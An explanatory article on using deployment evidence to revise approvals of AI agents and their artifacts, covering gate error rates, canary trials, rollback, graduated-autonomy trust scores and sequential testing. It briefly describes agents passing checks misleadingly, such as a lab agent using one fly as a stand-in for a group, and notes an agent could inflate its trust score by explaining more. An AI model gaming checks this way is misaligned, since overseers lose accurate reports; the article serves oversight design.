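# Using evidence from deployment to correct earlier approvals of AI agents and their work

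## What a review decides before use, and what use reveals afterwards

AI agents are programs built around language models that carry out tasks by running code, calling other software and editing files. Much of what they make stays in use after the task is done. An agent asked to process a batch of invoices may write a small program for the job, and other agents and people may keep using it for months. Someone usually checks such a product before it goes into use, but some of those checks reach the wrong conclusion. Correcting an approval with evidence from deployment means watching what happens in use, lowering or withdrawing the trust that the check granted, and fixing the check itself.

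Software companies have long released new versions to a few users first, watched for errors, and gone back to the old version if they found any. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) applies this routine to agents' stored instructions. Drug regulators likewise approve a medicine after trials on a limited number of patients, keep collecting reports of side effects, and sometimes withdraw the approval.

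In a company whose agents share a library of small tools, a coding agent might write and submit a tool that reads the dates off supplier invoices. The tool must pass a gate before it enters the library. A gate is any check that comes before use, whether human review, automated tests, an evaluation, or a mix. The tool is an artifact, meaning something an AI system produces that others will run or rely on. Code changes and skills are artifacts too. A skill is a stored set of instructions, often with code, that an agent loads to do a kind of task.

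A gate can admit a defective tool (a false accept) or turn away a sound one (a false reject). In *Bounded Loops*, a study of automated gates for agents, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) insist on reporting both rates, because a gate that rejects everything has no false accepts but is useless. Once a tool is in the library, each use has a runtime outcome: a success, an error, a retry, a revert, a complaint or an incident. "Usage signal" is a wider term for any measurement of use from which someone infers trust, including ratings and download counts.

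### The arithmetic of a gate

Suppose agents submit 1,000 tools, 100 of them defective, and the gate passes 95% of sound tools and 20% of defective ones. It admits 855 sound tools and 20 defective ones, so the defective share falls from 10% of the tools submitted to about 2.3% of the 875 admitted. The gate also rejects 45 sound tools.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a paper on imperfect checkers, has the same sum in symbols. Let *p* be the share of submissions that are sound, τ the chance that the gate accepts a sound one, and *f* the chance that it accepts a defective one. A submission is sound and accepted with probability τ*p*, and accepted at all with probability τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*). The defective share of what gets in is then

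*f*(1 − *p*) / (τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The gate's effect is easier to see in odds. The odds that a tool is defective are 1 to 9 before the gate and 20 to 855, or about 1 to 43, after it. The gate has divided the odds by τ/*f*, which is 4.75, and it will keep doing so as long as its two rates hold, whatever share of submissions is defective. So if the submissions get worse, the library gets worse, even though the gate hasn't changed. When 30% of submissions are defective, 8.3% of admitted tools are defective. When half are defective, 17.4% of admitted tools are, and above about 83%, most new admissions are defective. To keep the library at 2.3% defective when 30% of submissions are defective, the gate would have to admit only about 5% of defective tools instead of 20%.

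Submissions can get worse without anyone becoming careless. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) analyse a system that generates candidates, verifies them, keeps those that pass and retrains on them. As the easy discoveries run out, new valid items become rarer. A fixed false-accept rate that did little damage early on can then admit invalid items faster than new valid ones, unless invalid candidates also become rarer. They call this the contamination trap. A tool library plausibly has the same problem once it holds all the obvious tools.

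Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that retries also weaken a gate, because the risk of passing a defective tool compounds across attempts. If an agent may resubmit a rejected tool twice, and a defective tool has an independent 20% chance of passing each time, 49% of defective tools eventually get in and the defective share of the library rises to about 5%. Real retries are unlikely to be independent, since a small edit leaves most of the tool unchanged, so the 49% is only an illustration.

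The 95% and 20% are invented, but measured gates are not obviously better. Bhardwaj and colleagues examined the gates in a catalogue of 69 automated tasks and found 47 defects in gates that had shipped and passed review. After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 deliberately spoiled artifacts. They then froze the gates and tested them on artifacts spoiled in a new way, with the structure kept but the content removed. The gates accepted 14 of 60 defective items and rejected none of 35 sound ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated checkers, reports that one language model judging answers to mathematics problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another checker, AceMath-7B-RM, rejected right answers at a higher rate than it accepted wrong ones.

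| Gate | Defective items accepted | Sound items rejected | Defective share of library, 10% of submissions defective | Same, 30% defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 20% | 5% | 2.3% | 8.3% |
| Frozen gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues | 23.3% | 0% | 2.5% | 9.1% |
| Language model on mathematics, *Checking the Checkers* | 33.6% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, *Checking the Checkers* | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.4% | 1.4% |

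The last two columns apply each gate's measured rates to the imaginary library, which is a weak extrapolation because an error rate depends on both the gate and the mix of defects. The increase from 0 in 209 to 14 in 60 shows how much the rate can vary with the kind of defect.

### Why review cannot settle everything beforehand

The date tool passed its tests because the tests contained only American invoices, which put the month first. British suppliers put the day first. If a British invoice is dated 31/12, the tool stops with an error because there is no month 31, but if it is dated 03/04, the tool returns 4 March instead of 3 April, with no error to alert anyone.

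*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) reports a case in which test inputs differed from use. Two agents running on Amazon's Nova Pro model passed an initial check of five single questions each, with helpfulness scores of 0.87 and 0.83. In conversations of several turns, Nova Pro's score fell to 0.22, below the required 0.70, and the exercise ended in a simulated demotion. Better test questions would have caught this problem, but the failures in *CARE* (2026) were harder to catch before release. Jiang, Lei and colleagues replaced the outside model behind a food-delivery company's customer-service agent with one trained in-house on old conversations. Some failures appeared only after release, when the new model met situations that its own earlier replies had created and that the old model's conversations could not have contained.

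Agents also use tools together, and a review that examines 875 tools one at a time covers none of the roughly 382,000 pairs they can form. Even if no tools interact badly, an agent that draws ten tools at random from a library in which 2.3% are defective has about a one-in-five chance of picking at least one defective tool. For whole AI systems, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that risks may arise unpredictably as systems interact with users, institutions and one another.

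Conditions also change after approval. While the agent that Jiang and colleagues describe is serving customers, the company revises its business rules, the tools' formats change and engineers patch the prompts, so behaviour that was right last month can be wrong now. The date tool can break when a supplier redesigns an invoice, even if nobody has changed the tool's code.

A patient reviewer could anticipate some of this, but reviewers have little time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners, starts from the observation that code has become easier to produce while the attention needed to review it has stayed scarce. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a code repository) that AI agents had written on GitHub. About 61% received no review. Other AI agents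 often did all the reviewing for the rest, and humans took part in reviewing only about 16% of the total.

The volume of submissions seems to explain low review rates better than neglect of AI-written code as such. In the same data, agents' pull requests got a review slightly more often than human-written ones in repositories that had both, 71% against 65%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports similar evidence from AI research repositories. Merged pull requests with detectable AI use had a review rate typically 8.1 percentage points lower than the others, but the gap disappears when the count is weighted by contributor. The accounts that submitted the most had the lowest review rates, below 30%.

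Overload of that sort lets more defective tools through the gate. If the library's reviewers examine half the submissions properly and approve the other half without checking them, the gate passes 60% of defective tools, and the defective share of the library rises from 2.3% to 6.4%. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) argues that people cannot inspect everything agents produce, and proposes treating deployed code as provisional and continuing to review it while it runs. It is a vision paper, so the proposed system is untested.

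### The correction loop

Correction after approval takes several steps. The gate admits the date tool, and agents start to use it. Only this use can produce evidence. An outcome follows, perhaps an error on a British invoice or a supplier's complaint about a late payment. A person or program then attributes the outcome to an item, in this case the date tool and not the agent that called it, and trust in the tool falls. The last step is to demote the tool, roll it back or retire it. Demotion gives it less traffic, fewer permissions or a lower rank, rollback withdraws it and restores the version it replaced, and retirement removes it from the library. Evidence can be missing because later retries may hide an agent's errors (masking) and because nobody sees how the rejected tools would have performed (selective labels).

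Jiang and colleagues run such a loop in production. Their new model served part of the real traffic, and a separate, outside model screened its conversations continuously. A suspected failure counted only if an independent review confirmed it, and conversations the review could not settle counted as neither failures nor passes. Over five rounds of correction, the new model's rate of confirmed failures in their inspection test fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for the model it was replacing. They corrected the model mostly by retraining it, which goes further than withdrawing a tool, but the steps leading up to the correction are the same.

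Attributing a failure to its cause is the step most likely to go wrong. If a payment goes out in the wrong month, the date tool may be at fault, or the calling agent may have passed it the wrong page. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Zhang and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, had experts mark the cause, and ran the strongest automated methods they could evaluate on the logs. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) reports that an automated tool did much better, agreeing with human auditors on the broad category of failure in 117 of 125 cases. But a skill had caused all of those failures, and the tool only had to sort them by type. Maintaining a tool library requires a different task, which is finding what caused a failure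 from an ordinary log.

Two of the designs are cautious about assigning blame. In *AECG* (2026), two independent judges read the record of a failed run. Either may abstain, and a skill is blamed only if both name it. They are told to test rival explanations and reminded that an agent may not have followed a skill it had loaded. Jiang and colleagues replay the failure where possible, changing one component at a time, and allow "unknown" as an answer. This caution protects sound tools from blame, but it also discards some real failures, so correction takes longer.

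### Correcting an approval and correcting the gate

Withdrawing the date tool corrects a single approval, while adding British invoices to the tests corrects the gate and so affects every later submission. The added invoices are also a reason to run the new tests on tools already in the library. Jiang and colleagues treat the two kinds of correction separately. They repair a tool when it is faulty, and when the evidence does not support a verdict, they recalibrate the evaluator and discard the label.

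It is easy to fix a flaw in one gate and miss the same flaw in others. Bhardwaj and colleagues had a gate for runbooks (written operating procedures) that accepted a document with all seven required headings and nothing beneath them. They repaired it, but three other gates in the same catalogue, for privacy policies, confidentiality agreements and data-processing terms, had the same flaw, which remained until a new kind of spoiled document exposed it.

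Withdrawing the date tool and changing the gate require different evidence. One confirmed defect is enough to justify withdrawing the tool, but it is much weaker evidence about the gate's overall error rate, because a gate that passes 20% of defective tools is expected to let in about 20 per thousand submissions. How observed failures should change the 2.3% figure is a statistical question. Changing the gate also has a larger downside than withdrawing one tool. A stricter gate that passed 10% of defective tools and 80% of sound ones would reduce the defective share of the library to 1.4%, but it would reject 180 sound tools per thousand submissions instead of 45.

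Both corrections depend on records. Li (2026) argues in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, that a library must record why it admitted each skill so that later maintenance can demote, revise or remove the skill. Without that record, the company can delete the date tool but cannot tell which test led it to admit the tool, or which other tools it admitted because of the same test.

### Delay, harm and manipulated signals

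Suppose the date tool fails on one call in fifty. At five calls a day, the first failure takes ten days to appear on average, and then someone has to notice and trace it. The detection delay is the time from the first harmful outcome to the decision to act. A tool that agents rarely call can stay in the library for a long time supported only by its original approval.

At 500 calls a day, evidence builds up quickly because there are ten failures daily, but each failure is a payment with the wrong date. If the company takes a week to act, it will have 70 misdated payments. Rollback restores the old tool but doesn't correct those payments. Li makes the general point that gates based on usefulness in actual use are realistic and take few resources to run, but may admit harmful skills before there is enough evidence against them.

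All of this assumes that the signals can be trusted. A tool's author may want it to rank high, and an agent can easily generate calls and ratings. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a related weakness inside gates, which they call self-attestation, where the thing being judged supplies the value that the check examines. A library that counts a call as successful whenever the tool returns a result has the same weakness in its monitoring, so it logs a success even when the date tool turns 3 April into 4 March.

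## How approvals are made revisable, and what teams do in practice

To correct its approval of the date tool, the invoice company needs a record of which version passed review. Suppose the library lists the tool as "passed", but an engineer has edited it twice since then. If the faulty line was there during the review, the review process failed to catch it and needs repair. If a later edit added the line, it was never reviewed, and the company needs a rule that edited tools go back for review. Without a record of the approved version, the company can't tell which of these problems it has to fix.

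### What an approval record contains

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a monograph based on 164 scholarly works, 100 practitioner records and other sources, ties each verdict to the versions of the artifact and the check, and to the environment in which the check ran. The company has now added British invoices to its tests, so it needs the version of the check to list every tool that passed only the old tests and run the new ones on them. It also needs a record of the environment because some date software follows the machine's regional settings. The same code can read 03/04 as 3 April on a British server and as 4 March on an American one, so a pass on one is weak evidence about the other.

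The monograph also distinguishes a check that did not run properly from one that ran properly but was too weak to tell good work from bad. Either can be logged as "passed". The company has to repair its test system if the tests crashed before they reached the date tool, but it has to write better test cases if they ran only on American invoices.

Verdicts never change in this scheme. When a tool fails and its author fixes it, the fixed tool gets a new identity and its own verdict, and the old failure stays on file. If authors could fix tools in place, the library would contain approvals for code that nobody had examined.

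### Four states before a change becomes permanent

Good records are harder to keep for agents that rewrite their own prompts, memories, tool settings and workflows as they work. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes four states for each update: candidate, audit-passed, canary and committed.

The system first freezes a proposed change as a candidate. The operator then audits the candidate on fresh tasks that played no part in creating it. To pass, it must clearly improve at least one objective that the operator chose in advance, and it must not reduce any protected ability by more than a set margin. It must also satisfy every mandatory rule, such as a limit on which tools the agent may use, no matter how high it scores. A candidate that passes goes into a canary, where it handles a limited share of real work. If it meets criteria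 that the operator also fixed beforehand, it becomes the agent's permanent configuration. Otherwise, the operator contains it and restores the previous configuration.

The audit compares protected abilities with those of a fixed reference version rather than the version currently running. If each update could lose one percentage point against its predecessor, ten approved updates could lose ten points, and rolling back the tenth would recover only one. The operator may replace the reference only after a separate test against the old one, so that the accumulated losses remain visible.

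The canary can limit the share of requests, the group of users, the tools available, the number of tool calls, or the time and money the agent may spend. For an agent that only summarises documents, sending it a fraction of the traffic may be enough. For one that can alter records, Lonkar suggests running it in the background without letting its actions take effect, or having someone approve each action. The plan must state what condition will stop the trial and who has the authority to stop it. The organisation should decide who has that authority before seeing any results, and the choice depends on the organisation and on how much harm the change could do.

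The agent may not modify itself during the canary trial. If it did, the results would come from a mixture of versions, and the version that became permanent might have passed neither the audit nor the trial. Any revised version has to start again as a new candidate, unless the operator has a separately justified method for approving continuous learning.

For each canary trial, the operator keeps digital fingerprints of the old and new versions, the start and end times, the amount of traffic, the measurements and alerts, and the reason for any rollback. Lonkar also wants operators to test the rollback procedure. For example, if a new version has reorganised the agent's memory, the old version may be unable to read it, and the operator will need a snapshot from before the change. Some actions cannot be undone, and the operator should identify those before the trial starts and control them more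 strictly.

Lonkar tested only the audit, and only in simulation. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and in each of 3,000 simulated campaigns the gate evaluated ten changes, about half of them harmful. When the everyday evaluator scored changes 0.25 too high, a change that actually lowered the score by 0.10 appeared to raise it by 0.15. A gate that used these scores without correction admitted at least one harmful change in 2,997 campaigns. A second gate, which measured the evaluator's error on a separate sample and subtracted it, admitted no harmful changes.

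The careful gate also needed a lot of data to accept good changes. With 5,000 observations per sample, it accepted only 53% to 76% of them, depending on the evaluator's bias. With 20,000, it accepted them all, but the simulated gains were large and easy to detect. In another test, the separate sample was unrepresentative and gave an estimate of 0.05 for the evaluator's generosity, when the true value was 0.25. The careful gate then admitted harmful changes in every campaign. Even a rigorous audit can rely on an unrepresentative sample, which is a good reason to run a canary after it.

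### A running score for each agent

Lonkar's scheme evaluates one change at a time. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes software that evaluates the agent continuously and adjusts its permissions. The design uses services that AWS sells. AWS reports no results from using it, so it is evidence only of what a vendor considers sensible.

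The software computes a trust score from 0 to 100 based on the agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy (completing tasks correctly) counts for 25%. Safety (staying within boundaries and using only permitted tools), consistency (using tools in the usual pattern) and compliance (reasoning before acting and following the guardrails) count for 20% each. Efficiency (avoiding needless retries) counts for 15%. The score places the agent in one of four tiers.

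| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | None; every agent starts here | Read and list |
| Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Also write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, with review of anomalies |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Everything, with checks only afterwards |

An agent moves up a tier only if its score stays above that tier's entry score for the whole window of 50 actions. It moves down as soon as its score leaves its tier's range, its safety score drops below a separate floor, or the software detects an injection attack (hidden instructions that try to hijack the agent). The five-point gap between the scores for entering and leaving a tier keeps an agent near a boundary from constantly moving up and down.

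The separate safety floor is essential because an agent with zero for safety and full marks for everything else would score 80, enough to enter the Trusted tier. The share of proposed actions that human operators reject also caps the safety score. If they reject 30%, it cannot exceed 70, and an agent with full marks elsewhere would score at most 94. That is too low to enter the top tier, which requires 96, but high enough to stay there, unless the safety floor is above 70. AWS gives no figure for the floor.

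When safety falls below the floor, the software narrows the agent's permissions and redeploys the last version that passed the release tests. A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the new permissions, so they don't depend on the agent's cooperation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the same point about human review, where a reviewer's rejection is only advice if the action remains possible.

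The two sources differ on whether good behaviour in one kind of task should count towards another. The monograph proposes widening an agent's authority separately for each class of action, using only evidence from that class. AWS uses a single score, and an agent on probation can only read and list, so it earns permission to write by reading and listing well. Human approval of high-risk actions in the next tier reduces the danger that the agent will write badly, but doesn't remove it.

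AWS also mixes invented tasks with known correct behaviour into a small share of the traffic. This is a sensible way to look for failures that raise no error, but it checks only which tools the agent called and in what order, not the wording of its answer. A planted British invoice would probably not expose the date tool's error, because the agent would still call the right tool at the right time, even though the tool returned the wrong date.

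### When to retrain, alert or roll back

Reducing permissions or restoring an older version is not always the right response to falling performance. If conditions have changed, the old version may do no better than the new one, and if the incoming data are corrupt, retraining will only teach the model their errors. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) propose rules for choosing among responses in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*. Their framework is for conventional machine-learning models that make predictions from a stream of data, not for agents.

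The system retrains a model only if a statistical detector has flagged a change, at least 70% of the correct answers for the training period have arrived, and the model's accuracy has dropped by at least five percentage points. If there are signs of trouble but not all three conditions are met, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model. A retrained model first gets 20% of the traffic and then all of it, while the old model stays available for rollback. The system rolls back if the new model does worse than the old one by a set margin, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the incoming data look corrupt.

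After a rollback, the system waits before retraining, and how long depends on the cause. If the data were corrupt, it waits until they have been clean for a while or a long timer runs out. If the new model was simply poor, the wait is shorter, and a severe drop in accuracy can end it early. Sadeghian and colleagues also warn against rolling back just because the new model often disagrees with the old one, since a correct new model should disagree with an outdated one after a real change in the world.

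They compared the framework with six other policies on 13 data streams, eight of them real and five with artificial changes added to real data. They expected it to at least match the simpler policies everywhere, but it did not. When a retraining was weighted no more heavily than a single wrong prediction, the policies that retrained freely had the best or joint-best average result on every stream. The framework beat three simple policies at once (retraining at every detected change, retraining on a schedule, and never retraining) on only four streams, and only within certain ranges of that weight. On one of them, it won when a retraining was weighted as heavily as 41 to 1,013 wrong predictions.

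Removing the canary trial and rollback from the framework improved the net result on 11 of the 13 streams at the low retraining cost and worsened it on one. The canary had rejected many retrained models that would have helped. It also slowed the response to change. A full cycle of detection, retraining and trial took about 6,390 predictions from the start of a change, and the canary accounted for 3,700 of them. The framework therefore can't keep up with changes that come more often than that.

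Rollback gave no advantage even on a stream of subtly corrupted data that Sadeghian and colleagues designed to test its value. In 22 of 30 runs, the framework rolled back after the corruption began, but in all 30 it performed worse than the policies that retrained freely. The waiting rules did better in a follow-up. A single fixed waiting period left the system locked when a real change arrived, while the cause-specific rules did not. But the researchers built that stream to produce this situation, so it shows that the problem can occur, but not how often.

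These results are a reason not to assume that a canary's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but they probably understate its value for agents. A canary is partly meant to prevent rare, severe failures, such as an agent deleting an account or sending money to the wrong place. The experiment treats all wrong predictions as equally bad, so it misses much of that benefit. The correct answer also always arrives in these streams, usually after 800 further predictions, whereas nobody can count on that with an agent's work.

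### Review that continues in production

Aleti and colleagues propose a continuing review in which AI agents watch deployed code for unusual execution traces, changes in resource use, security signals and departures from expected behaviour. Developers then inspect selected evidence about the code. The proposal contains no thresholds and no rule for withdrawing code, so it leaves open what should happen after an alarm. Someone will also have to measure how often the monitoring agents raise false alarms and miss defects.

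| Design | Signal | Threshold | Possible actions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonkar | Task success, tool errors, policy violations and similar measures during the canary | Operator sets it before the trial | Commit the change, or contain it and restore the old configuration | Fixed criteria, plus a named authority who can stop the trial |
| AWS | Score over 50 actions, separate safety score, operators' rejections | Tier boundaries, safety floor | Change permissions, redeploy an old version, block all tools | Software, with an emergency stop for operators |
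| Sadeghian and colleagues | Accuracy, change detector, data quality | Five-point loss and 70% of answers for retraining; set margin for rollback | Retrain, alert, roll back | Software; alerts go to people |
| Aleti and colleagues | Execution traces, resource use, security signals | None given | None specified | AI agents monitor; developers inspect evidence |

The designs depend on different signals. Sadeghian and colleagues' design requires that the correct answer eventually be known, which makes its thresholds easy to interpret but limits where it can be used. AWS can score an agent without knowing every correct answer, but its score mixes results with habits such as explaining a plan before acting, so an agent could raise its score by explaining more without doing better work. Lonkar leaves the operator to choose the signals, which is most of the difficulty.

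### Why trust falls faster than it rises

AWS's rules explicitly make promotion harder than demotion. An agent needs 50 good actions to move up but can move down after one bad one. Lonkar's rules are also asymmetric, requiring positive evidence to make a change permanent. In a cautious deployment, they keep the old version if an audit is inconclusive. The argument for this asymmetry is that a defective item does more damage with every use, while the company can later restore an item it wrongly demoted.

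A demotion rule will also demote many sound items, because most items in a well-run library are sound. In the library of 855 sound tools and 20 defective ones, a rule that catches 90% of the defective tools over some period and wrongly demotes 5% of the sound ones would demote 18 defective tools and about 43 sound ones, so around 70% of demotions would be mistakes. The rule is still worthwhile if leaving a defective tool in place does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as demoting a sound one. That seems likely for a tool that handles payments, but it may not be true of one that formats meeting notes.

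A stricter gate makes this problem worse. The one considered earlier would admit 720 sound tools and 10 defective ones, and the same demotion rule would then remove 36 of the sound tools and 9 of the defective ones, so four in five demotions would be mistakes. The company would have fewer bad tools, but its engineers would see mostly false alarms and might start to ignore them.

Wrong demotions can also last, because a demoted tool gets fewer calls and so produces less evidence that could reverse the decision. Under AWS's scheme, an agent sent back to probation can only read and list, so its next 50 actions will provide little evidence about whether it can write safely. Some skill libraries retire skills entirely, which ends the evidence altogether. It therefore makes sense to match the response to the danger. A suspected error in a payment tool could trigger immediate withdrawal, while a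 slow meeting-notes tool could keep most of its traffic until more evidence arrives. In both cases, the company should count how many demotions it later reverses, since otherwise it can't tell how often it demotes tools wrongly.

### What organisations say about monitoring

Many organisations do not seem close to using rules like these. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops that the US standards body NIST held in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme.

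They divide monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, its security, its legal compliance, and its large-scale effects. In all six, participants complained of having no trusted standards for what to measure or how. Good measures vary by use, so a tool built for one system may be little help with another. Companies that buy AI systems often cannot inspect how they work, and vendors release new features faster than customers can work out how to monitor them.

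Even a team with good monitoring may not know how to respond to a problem. Rao and colleagues collected concerns from people who work on AI systems. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and another asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" Approval records, stopping rules and tested rollback procedures are meant to address these concerns. Rao and colleagues did not survey how common each concern is, and practice may have changed since the spring of 2025.

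### What developers check after an agent has run

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) studied individual habits in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* by interviewing 17 developers in July and August 2025. All the developers used software agents at work at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The sample is small and leans towards experienced users at a rich company, so ordinary practice is probably less careful.

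The developers described setting limits before a run, planning the work with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing its output afterwards. They talked most about reviewing output and rarely watched an agent live. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because developers had already cut the work into small tasks, which agents finished quickly.

After a run, developers compared the new code with the old, ran tests, tried the program by hand, or asked another language model to judge it. How carefully they checked depended on the stakes. One developer working on a larger system read and approved every line, while others let agents work freely on prototypes. Several complained that reviewing an agent's code took longer because they hadn't written it, and that they had to review everything again after each requested fix because the agent might have changed other parts.

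To save time, some developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The date tool also passed its tests. When developers approve code because it passed its tests, their review adds little to the automated gate, even though the record may list both a test result and a human approval.

Nearly all of this review takes place soon after the agent finishes, and much of it before anyone else relies on the code. It is closer to an initial check than to correction based on evidence from use. None of the four kinds of oversight consists of monitoring code in production and reconsidering the approval if the code fails. This may be partly because the interviews asked about the time before, during and after an agent's run, not about what happened to the code later. Still, the developers apparently did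 not consider dealing with production failures part of overseeing the agent.

### What an audit can find afterwards

Auditing an agent's work in more depth can reveal errors that ordinary checks miss. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on routine research tasks. The team runs the agents under fixed conditions and examines their outputs, logs and failures afterwards, rather than watching them work. The cases come from one laboratory, and the paper is not fully independent of the interview study because Passi worked on both.

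One task used video of fruit flies under a light that switched on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, and then average across the flies. Its final numbers fell within the allowed tolerance, so it passed. The researchers discovered only by going through its steps that it had used a single fly to stand in for the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

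Outcome data would have helped little here because the outcome was right. The method would have failed on another set of flies, but the first sign of that might have been a wrong scientific result much later. The audit also suggests requiring the agent to submit the averages for each fly, so that the automated check could compare those as well.

Audits like this take a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker, but its explanation can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to spot. At the invoice company's 500 calls a day, nobody could read every log, so someone would have to choose which runs to audit.

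The laboratory's lead researcher uses quick visual checks to narrow the search for errors. In a task about how flies walk, he plots the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they don't, something went wrong earlier in the analysis. But this check misses some errors. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without an error, and the plot still looks plausible.

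## How much runtime evidence it takes to overturn an approval

One log that shows the date tool swapping day and month is enough reason for an engineer to withdraw it. But most failures come without an explanation, and a call can also fail because the network dropped or the agent sent a blank page. The company therefore often has to judge from the number of failures whether a tool is defective.

### How failures change the odds

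Suppose sound tools fail on 1% of calls and defective ones on 10%. Agents call a newly admitted tool 20 times, and three calls fail. Before those calls, as calculated earlier, the odds that the tool was defective were about 1 to 43. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by how much likelier the evidence is from a defective tool than from a sound one. A failure is ten times as likely from a defective tool, so each failure multiplies the odds by 10. A success is slightly less likely (90% against 99%), so each success multiplies them by 0.909. Three failures and 17 successes multiply the odds by

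10³ × 0.909¹⁷ ≈ 198.

The odds are now about 4.6 to 1 in favour of a defect, or a probability of 82%. The table gives the result for other numbers of failures and for two other libraries from the earlier examples, one with the stricter gate and one where 30% of submissions are defective.

| Failures in 20 calls | Original library (2.3% defective) | Stricter gate (1.4%) | Worse submissions (8.3%) |
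|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 2.2% | 13% |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 62% |
| 3 | 82% | 73% | 95% |
| 4 | 98% | 97% | 99.5% |

After two failures in 20 calls, a tool in the original library is still probably sound, but a tool in a library with worse submissions is probably defective. Demoting a tool can be worthwhile even when it is probably sound. If leaving a defective tool in place does ten times as much harm as demoting a sound one, the company should demote a tool whenever the probability of a defect is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Two failures in 20 calls are enough to meet that threshold in all three libraries.

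The calculation assumes that, whether the tool is sound or defective, one call's failure doesn't change the chance that the next call fails. Agents often break this assumption by retrying. If an agent sent the same unreadable invoice three times, the three failures count as only one, and the probability of a defect is about 4% instead of 82%. Counting distinct invoices instead of calls would remove this error, but not others, such as a network fault that affects many invoices at once.

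The example is also easy because its defective tools fail so often. The date tool fails on 2% of calls, only twice the rate of a sound tool, so each failure only doubles the odds that it is defective. Collecting as much evidence as in the example takes about 37 calls on average for a tool that fails 10% of the time, but about 1,350 for one that fails 2% of the time. Those 1,350 calls would take nine months at five calls a day, but less than three days at 500 a day.

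### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tool has handled 300 calls without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Dividing three by the number of failure-free calls gives approximately the same upper limit.

Three hundred successes support only a modest claim about the tool's reliability, because a tool that fails once in a thousand calls would produce the same record 74% of the time. To lower the bound on the failure rate to one in 10,000 calls, the company would need about 30,000 calls without a failure.

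The amount of testing needed becomes impractical when failures must be very rare. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites a calculation for self-driving cars by the research organisation RAND. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least that safe, its maker would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death.

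### Why repeated checking causes false alarms

A company that monitors its tools will want to check the results every day, or after every call. Ordinary significance tests aren't designed for repeated checks. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the company runs it once, on an amount of data fixed in advance. The measured failure rate fluctuates by chance, so each extra check is another opportunity for a false alarm.

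In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) used simulations at Netflix to measure how often repeated checking causes false alarms. They compared two streams of data that did not truly differ, with up to 5,000 observations each, and ran each test after every new pair. In 100 simulations, two standard tests set to a 5% error rate raised 57 and 64 false alarms, while a test designed for repeated checking raised none. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference*, Lindon, Ham and colleagues (2024) add that an uncorrected test is certain to raise a false alarm if repeated for long enough.

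The multipliers from Bayes' rule can be used to build a test that stays valid under repeated checking. Suppose a gambler stakes one dollar against the claim that a tool is sound. Each failure multiplies the gambler's money by 10 and each success by 0.909. If the tool is sound, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.909 = 1, so the game is fair. A player in a fair game who can't go into debt has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 (Ville's inequality). The company can therefore check after every call for as long as it likes, demote a tool as soon as the gambler's money reaches $20, and wrongly demote at most 5% of sound tools.

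Two failures within the first 18 calls are enough to reach the threshold of 20. But because sound tools are so common in the library, a tool that has just reached the threshold has only a 32% chance of being defective. Raising the threshold to 200 would cut wrong demotions from about 43 to about four, but a tool that fails on 10% of calls would be demoted after roughly 37 calls instead of roughly 21. The higher threshold looks better for most tools.

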